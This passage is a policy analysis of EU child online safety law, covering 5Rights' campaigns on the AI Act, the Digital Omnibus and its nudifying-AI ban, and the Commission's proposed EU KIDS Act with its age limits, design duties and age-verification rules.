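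That leaves the ban in Article 5, which would require an authority to show that the app exploits a vulnerability due to Jonas's age, that it materially distorts his behaviour, and that significant harm follows or is reasonably likely to follow. Lost sleep and isolation might count as significant harm, but this is open to argument. Jonas or his parents can complain to an authority, which can investigate. The guidelines on Article 28 of the Digital Services Act also cover AI tools, but only on online platforms, and a stand-alone companion app may not be one.

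Under 5Rights' amendments, the app would be high-risk because it appeals to teenagers and has no age check. The provider would have to look for dangers such as emotional dependence before launch and reduce them through design. If the authority had sufficient reason to suspect exploitation, it would have to investigate. It could read the messages in which designers discussed the farewell line, check which conversations they used to train the model, find out whether the model rewards longer sessions, and study the effect on users like Jonas. The provider would have to prove that it complied.

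The amendments would not necessarily take the app away from him, because high-risk systems remain legal if they meet the requirements. 5Rights had also kept the words "in order to", so the company could argue that it never set out to distort anyone's behaviour, a defence the adopted ban does not allow.

### The guidelines on prohibited practices

After Parliament approved the act, 5Rights Foundation's *AI Act has potential to transform children's online experience* (2024) asked for guidelines specifying that vulnerabilities due to age apply to everyone under 18, and explaining how to invoke the ban for children. The Commission published guidelines on the prohibited practices in February 2025.

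5Rights Foundation's *AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children are now illegal* says the guidelines include several provisions it had proposed. They apply the ban to all under-18s in light of the UN Convention, recognise the risks of addictive design, flag chatbots that mimic human interaction as particularly harmful to children, and acknowledge that harm can build up over time. 5Rights had published a request for the under-18s provision a year earlier. The points about chatbots and cumulative harm would help Jonas, although the guidelines do not bind courts and cannot reverse the burden of proof.

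The act does not define vulnerability, and Rebrean and Malgieri (2025) try to interpret the term in *Vulnerability in the EU AI Act*. Dreyer treats the reference to age as an indirect "gateway" for children's rights into a law with few explicit provisions on them. Kurian reads it as giving advocates grounds to oppose AI toys that encourage dangerous behaviour, but adds that it remains unclear how child protection law applies to chatbots that induce emotional attachment. An age limit of 18 settles who can be vulnerable due to age but leaves open whether a particular system exploited that vulnerability, which is what a company would contest.

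5Rights still saw gaps in the act, which does not require companies to design AI with children's best interests in mind. 5Rights feared that the medical and safety exceptions to the emotion recognition ban would allow intrusive surveillance in schools. It also complained that the act treats children mainly as direct users and neglects decisions made about them. This is its weakest criticism, because much of Annex III concerns such decisions, including those on school admissions and public benefits.

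### The Digital Omnibus

In late 2025 the Commission prepared the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. 5Rights Foundation's *Children's rights must be safeguarded in the Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025), which 5Rights and 13 other organisations sent on 17 November, opposed any delay to key parts of the AI Act and any loophole for training AI on children's data. Two days later, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changes to the AI Act that included delays and wider permission to process sensitive data.

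A larger coalition of more than 80 organisations and experts wrote to the two responsible parliamentary committees on 23 February 2026. In Eurochild's *Children's Rights in the Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they asked for a ban on "nudifying" AI, which makes sexualised images of real people, and for a requirement that providers of general-purpose AI prevent such images or face criminal penalties. They also asked Parliament to exclude children's data from the new permission and to keep both the registration duties and the original deadlines for systems that affect children.

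Parliament adopted amendments on 26 March and approved the text agreed with the Council on 16 June, as recorded in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July.

The ban is the coalition's clearest success. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without explicit consent. A provider breaches the ban if generating such material is the system's purpose, or if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The ban therefore extends to general-purpose tools. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is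 higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The law leaves criminal penalties to member states.

Kurian had criticised the original act for relying on disclosure to deal with deepfakes, because fake nude images harm schoolgirls whether or not they are labelled. The new ban addresses much of that criticism, but it applies mainly to companies. The act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a boy who makes such an image of a girl in his class would be dealt with under criminal law or by his school.

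In *5Rights' Coalition help secure EU ban on nudifying AI but gaps remain*, 5Rights also credited its coalition with helping to maintain transparency requirements for high-risk systems. The registration duty at stake, however, concerned systems that providers claim are not high-risk under Article 6(3). The Commission had proposed to abolish the duty, but lawmakers kept it in a shorter form. Providers must still register these systems and name the exemption they rely on, but they no longer have to publish a summary of their reasons. Authorities can request the full assessment, but parents and charities cannot find the reasoning in the public database.

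The coalition failed to obtain an exception from the delays. High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including education, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The delay can have lasting effects because a system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Companies therefore have 16 more months to place exam-monitoring software on the market under the old conditions. Lawmakers shortened one delay, giving providers of existing generative AI systems four extra months to mark their output instead of the six the Commission had proposed.

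Toys remained within the high-risk rules, but 5Rights fears that a narrower definition of "safety component" will leave gaps. Software used solely for purposes such as convenience or user assistance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A talking doll is a difficult case if its conversation harms a child psychologically while every component works as designed.

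5Rights was most worried about the new Article 4a, which allows providers and deployers of many more AI systems to process special categories of personal data, such as health or ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The article contains no exception for children, and 5Rights called this a loophole in their right to privacy. The permission is narrower than "loophole" suggests, because the processing must be strictly necessary, other data must be inadequate for the purpose, and the provider must delete the data afterwards. Providers of high-risk systems already had a similar permission under the 2024 act.

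Excluding all children's data would also conflict with 5Rights' 2021 request that developers train AI on appropriate data and test it to ensure neutral or positive outcomes for children. Without any data about disabled pupils, a developer may be unable to discover that a system treats them unfairly. The group's objection is stronger against a separate proposal in the wider package, which would recognise AI development as a legitimate interest for processing personal data and is not limited to correcting bias.

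## Age-appropriate design rules, age limits and the proposed EU KIDS Act

5Rights' first two campaigns left gaps because the Article 28 guidelines do not bind platforms and the AI Act's high-risk duties apply only to certain uses. 5Rights therefore wanted one set of age-appropriate design rules for every digital service open to children. The EU first tried voluntary rules. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed a binding law, the EU KIDS Act, but combined its design rules with an age limit for social media accounts. A coalition led by 5Rights had opposed the idea of such a limit.

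### A standard and a code

In 2023 the European standards bodies published CEN-CENELEC Workshop Agreement 18016, a framework for age-appropriate digital services. It builds on a 2021 IEEE standard whose title refers to the "5Rights Principles for Children". A provider following the framework recognises that its users may be children, considers their capacities and rights, offers them fair terms, presents information in a way they can understand, and validates its design decisions.

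A workshop agreement has less standing than a European Standard. It records what the participants in one workshop agreed, and a provider that follows it is not legally presumed to comply with the Digital Services Act. Its influence comes mainly from other documents that cite it, such as the Article 28 guidelines.

The Commission also announced an EU code of conduct on age-appropriate design in 2022 and convened a special group to work on it. The guidelines then covered much of what the code was meant to cover. 5Rights Foundation welcomed them for codifying the principle that services should match children's developmental, cognitive and emotional needs. It is unclear whether a separate code will follow. A code would share the standard's main weakness, which is that the companies that profit most from keeping children online have the least reason to sign up.

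### Pressure for an age limit

Meanwhile, politicians began to call for a "digital age of majority", a minimum age for using social media independently. In October 2025 a committee of the European Parliament backed a limit of 16. It also wanted to ban engagement-based algorithms for minors, disable addictive features and prohibit gambling-like mechanisms such as loot boxes in children's games, as The Sun Malaysia reported. The full Parliament adopted the non-binding resolution, *Protection of minors online* (2025), on 26 November.

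France went ahead with its own law banning under-15s from social media. French lawmakers had to revise the bill after the Commission objected in a formal opinion that it overlapped with the Digital Services Act (Munch, 2026, *France bans under 15 from accessing social media*). In May 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that discussions about a minimum age "can no longer be ignored" and raised the possibility of a legal proposal that summer (Brandstätter, 2026, *Legal proposal on social media delay for children to be considered*).

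5Rights supported some age restrictions. In its paper *Access restrictions to protect children and their rights in the digital environment*, it proposed that providers should normally keep under-13s out of personalised services, in which it included social media, AI chatbots and many games. Teenagers would gain access to high-risk features in stages. 5Rights argued that regulators should ban companies from reaching children rather than ban children from the digital world. Either approach may prevent a 12-year-old from opening an account, but they differ in who must act and what triggers the restriction. Under the 5Rights proposal, a provider could open its service to younger children by making it suitable for them, an incentive that a fixed age limit does not provide.

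### The coalition's two statements

On 12 June 2026 a coalition led by 5Rights published the *Joint statement on potential new measures for child online safety*. The final version, dated 6 July, lists 99 organisations and 74 experts. The coalition urged von der Leyen to avoid a blanket "social media ban" or "delay", which it thought would push children towards unregulated services, deny older teenagers protection and discourage action against harmful business models. It also thought children who got round a ban would be particularly vulnerable.

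In 5Rights Foundation's *170+ organisations and experts call for tech to be certified as safe*, the signatories wanted independent safety certification before any service could reach children. Leanda Barrington-Leach, quoted in the statement, applies this to services "both big and small". The statement also cites polls, without identifying them, in which two thirds to three quarters of adults supported age limits but doubted that bans would work, and even more favoured making companies prove safety first.

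The Commission's Special Panel on Child Safety Online presented its report on 13 July. Its co-chairs, Maria Melchior and Jörg Fegert, made 39 recommendations, according to the French child protection association e-Enfance, which signed both of the coalition's statements. *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that the co-chairs proposed EU-wide restrictions on social media for under-13s. They also wanted providers to design services safely from the outset. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, noted that the recommendations extend beyond social media.

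The coalition responded on 8 September with 5Rights Foundation's *Joint statement on the ‘Child safety online’ report* (2026), which 94 organisations and 50 experts signed. They no longer asked the EU to refrain from age limits and accepted "proportionate age restrictions" if strong safety measures accompanied them. They also set out how a binding system should work:

1. The EU sets mandatory norms for each age group up to 18, with prohibited or age-restricted features, default settings and required safeguards.
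2. Every provider whose service is accessible to minors assesses its risks, and the service receives a risk category.
3. The provider obtains pre-certification, which means demonstrating full compliance before it launches, operates or updates the service.
4. Independent auditors check the service and its effects on an ongoing basis.
5. A board of independent experts, including representatives of children, helps the Commission to define and update the norms.
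6. Authorities investigate breaches and impose sanctions, which could include restrictions on market access and direct liability for harm to children.

Digital services usually reach millions of children before an authority examines them, and pre-certification would reverse that order. However, large platforms change their software constantly, and the statement does not distinguish a new recommender system from a corrected typo. If every update needed approval, authorities would face an enormous workload, and providers might postpone safety improvements. The coalition could address this problem by requiring new certification only for changes that affect risk, but it has not proposed such a threshold.

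### What the Commission proposed

The Commission adopted its proposal on 17 September, nine days after the coalition's second statement, so that statement is unlikely to have shaped the text much. KIDS stands for "Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy", and the proposal is unrelated to the American bill of the same name. Dreyer explains in his German-language overview, *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, that the proposal has more than 40 articles and would apply directly in every member state. It regulates design and largely leaves content alone. This allows the Commission to rely on the EU's power over the internal market, whereas standards for media content have traditionally been a national matter.

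The draft covers social networks, video-sharing platforms, app stores, online games, gaming platforms, AI companions and general chatbots, and places some duties on operating systems. It exempts non-profit encyclopaedias, educational and scientific repositories, open-source platforms and government services. It also does not cover messaging services. Dreyer finds this remarkable because a considerable share of the contact risks to minors arises there.

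Article 6 sets the age limit for accounts on social networks and video-sharing platforms with risky features. These include livestreaming to an open audience, contact with strangers, recommendations based on profiling, and designs that encourage heavy use. One such feature is enough, and Dreyer concludes that the limit would catch every large platform. It works as follows:

- **Under 13:** children cannot have their own accounts. From the age of three, they can use video services designed for young children through a parent's account, for up to an hour a day, with search and recommendations switched off.
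- **13 and 14:** a parent can set up a "mini account" with restricted features. The parent approves contacts and can shorten the daily limit of one hour but not extend it.
- **15 to 17:** teenagers can open their own accounts and keep the design protections until they turn 18.

Press summaries differ on these rules. LaCasse, in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, says accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds are limited to child-friendly video services, but Dreyer describes this as the rule for younger children. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*, reports a limit of one hour in total for under-13s, whereas Dreyer describes an hour on each service. Under Dreyer's version, a child who uses three services could spend three hours a day on them.

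The design duties in Chapter III would apply to every user unless the provider has established that the user is over 18. 5Rights offered platforms a similar choice in 2024, between protecting everyone to the standard children need and finding out who is an adult. According to *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026), Article 9 would prohibit social media and video-sharing designs that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. Galissaire, who signed both of the coalition's statements as an expert, gives examples including autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that draw minors back, and rewards for posting. Other duties would make profiles private by default and keep strangers from messaging minors.

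The proposed rules on AI would fill a gap in the AI Act. *KIDS Act* (Wery, 2026) summarises the definition of an AI companion as a system that maintains a lasting, personalised interaction and simulates or facilitates a social or emotional relationship. The app that 13-year-old Jonas used every night would clearly qualify. Stanciuc reports that AI companions would be off by default for minors, and that providers could not avoid their duties just by stating in their terms that the service is for adults only. The definition of a general chatbot excludes specialised tools such as educational applications, although the coalition also wanted binding rules for education technology.

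Chapter V specifies when providers must verify age and when they may estimate it. Providers would have six months from the law's date of application to identify account holders under 15. They would then have to deactivate any account whose holder's age they could not establish. An existing account needs no check if the provider can be highly confident that its holder is old enough, for example because of when the account was opened or because the holder has registered a credit card.

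Existing authorities would handle most of the enforcement. The authorities responsible for the Digital Services Act would supervise social media, video-sharing and gaming platforms and app stores, while those responsible for the AI Act would supervise AI companions and chatbots. According to LaCasse, very large platforms would have to demonstrate safety by design, submit compliance plans and have an independent auditor examine new products or services. The Commission could order corrections based on the auditor's report. It would have to conclude investigations within 90 days, and fines could reach 6% of worldwide annual revenue.

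### The September demands and the draft

| Demand of 8 September | Commission proposal | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory norms by age group for all services accessible to minors | Binding design duties for listed services; three age tiers for accounts | Partial |
| Risk assessment by all such services | Compliance plans from very large platforms; a published risk assessment before a video service admits under-13s | Partial |
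| Pre-certification before launch, operation or update | Very large platforms must demonstrate safety; an auditor examines new products | Partial |
| Continuing independent audits | Audits of new products, which can lead to corrective measures | Partial |
| A board of independent experts | Supervision mainly by existing authorities; the Commission can extend the list of risky features | Weak |
| Market access restrictions and direct liability | Fines of up to 6% of revenue and corrective measures | Partial |
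| One EU approach instead of national initiatives | A regulation with a single age limit | Close |
| No transfer of the burden to parents or children | Design duties on providers, but parents set up and supervise mini accounts | Partial |

Von der Leyen's description of the draft as "reversing the burden of proof" echoes the coalition's language. But the special panel had used the same idea in July, and 5Rights had asked for a reversed burden of proof in the AI Act as early as 2021. Her phrase is therefore evidence that the idea had spread, but not of which advocate persuaded the Commission.

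### An endless feed under both schemes

A start-up wants to launch a short-video app in the EU. The app selects videos by profiling each viewer, and its feed never ends.

Under the coalition's scheme, the company would need certification before launch. It would start by checking the norms for each age group. These might prohibit endless feeds for all minors or allow them for older teenagers, since the coalition left that decision to the EU and its experts. The company would then assess how the feed affects sleep, attention and exposure to harmful videos. If the feed broke the norms, the company would have to redesign it or keep the affected age groups out. After launch, auditors would examine what happened to the children who used it. If the company launched without certification, authorities could restrict its access to the market.

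The KIDS Act would settle the first question by banning endless feeds without meaningful breaks for minors and requiring the company to treat users as minors until it establishes otherwise. Ana, the 14-year-old from the Article 28 example, could not open an account herself, because profiling brings the app under Article 6. Her parents could set up a mini account for her. She could also watch without an account, and the design rules would then protect her, but the age limit would not apply. As a small firm, the company would probably not have to prove its safety to the Commission in advance, so an authority might discover a breach only after children had used the feed.

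The draft is therefore more specific than the coalition about the feature but less demanding about timing. Its design rules would remove profiling and endless scrolling from a minor's version of the app. Those features are the reason for keeping Ana out, so the case for excluding her is weaker if the rules work. The Commission can reply that enforcement takes time, since it opened its first TikTok case in February 2024 and needed two years to reach a preliminary view on addictive design.

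### The dispute over age limits and age checks

An age limit can protect younger children during such delays, and parents can understand it without knowing how a recommender system works. It may also help a family that would otherwise be the only one in a class to refuse a child an account. According to a parliamentary report cited by Euronews (2026), 78% of 13- to 17-year-olds check their devices hourly. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* adds that one age limit would remove diverging national rules and give children similar protection across the EU.

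The coalition's June objections are weaker against this proposal than against a simple ban, because the draft also covers games and chatbots and protects teenagers up to 18. Its warning about displacement still applies, since a 14-year-old who loses a social media account may move to a messaging service that the draft does not regulate. LaCasse reports that Australia's eSafety Commissioner found in August that teenagers were getting round the country's ban relatively easily, which raises doubts about how well age limits work. A limit may still delay some children, but the workarounds strengthen the argument for making the services themselves safer.

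Privacy is harder to reconcile with the draft, because a provider cannot exclude children without learning something about adults. The EDPB wrote in 2025 that child safety must be balanced with the privacy of all internet users. Agustín Reyna, director of the European Consumer Organisation, told The New York Times that age verification is "not a silver bullet" and raises serious data protection concerns, according to LaCasse. In response to such concerns, the Commission offers an open-source verification app that providers could integrate into their services. The app can limit what a platform learns, but it does not help people who lack the necessary documents. Critics warn that age-based protection alone may deepen the exclusion of disabled users, migrants and undocumented people, according to Euronews' *The EU wants to protect children online. What about everyone else?* (2026).

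Freedom of expression is also at stake, because children can still watch public videos without an account but generally need one to post, comment or join a group. The mini account lets 13- and 14-year-olds do some of this, but it gives parents control over their contacts. That is a serious drawback for a teenager seeking support that a parent disapproves of. The June signatories pointed out that children in vulnerable situations may face greater risks online while relying on digital spaces to find their communities.

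Daniel Friedlaender of the technology lobby group CCIA Europe told Reuters that collecting age data, identity credentials and information linking children to parents would attract cybercriminals. He also objected to "legal overlap and duplication". The security risk is a reason to collect less data and keep it separate, but platforms that already profile users in detail are poorly placed to call new data collection uniquely dangerous. The concern about overlap has support outside industry. Galissaire observes that one feature could fall under the Digital Services Act, the KIDS Act, the AI Act and consumer law, and the draft itself calls for coordination between authorities. In the Euronews opinion piece *The EU KIDS Act* (2026), the lawyer Peter Caddock warns that companies whose services are not aimed at children could also face new obligations, but 5Rights sees that broad reach as the purpose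 of such a law.

### The negotiations and the Digital Fairness Act

The proposal needs the agreement of Parliament and the Council (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). In late 2026 it was still at an early stage. The Commission collected comments until 26 November and promised to summarise them for both institutions (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*). Parliament's 2025 resolution favoured an age limit of 16, a year above the Commission's figure. France, which sits in the Council, already has a national law that uses 15.

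Lawmakers will also have to make the draft fit with the Digital Fairness Act, a planned reform of consumer law. Galissaire expects that reform to address many of the same design practices. In August, Brandstätter (2026) listed it in *Platforms set to see EU's full child-safety rulebook take shape by year-end* as one of several connected projects, along with reviews of the Article 28 guidelines and the audiovisual media rules. Leersen and Van Hoboken (2026) considered the current frameworks to be highly protective already, but suggested that the Digital Fairness Act could simplify age assurance duties and ease the Commission's burden of proof when it enforces minimum ages.

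Consumer law protects adults too. If the Digital Fairness Act restricted endless feeds for everyone, a platform would not need to know a user's age to apply the restriction. The KIDS Act would then matter most for protections that only children need, such as limits on contact with strangers, and fewer adults would have to prove their age to use an ordinary service.
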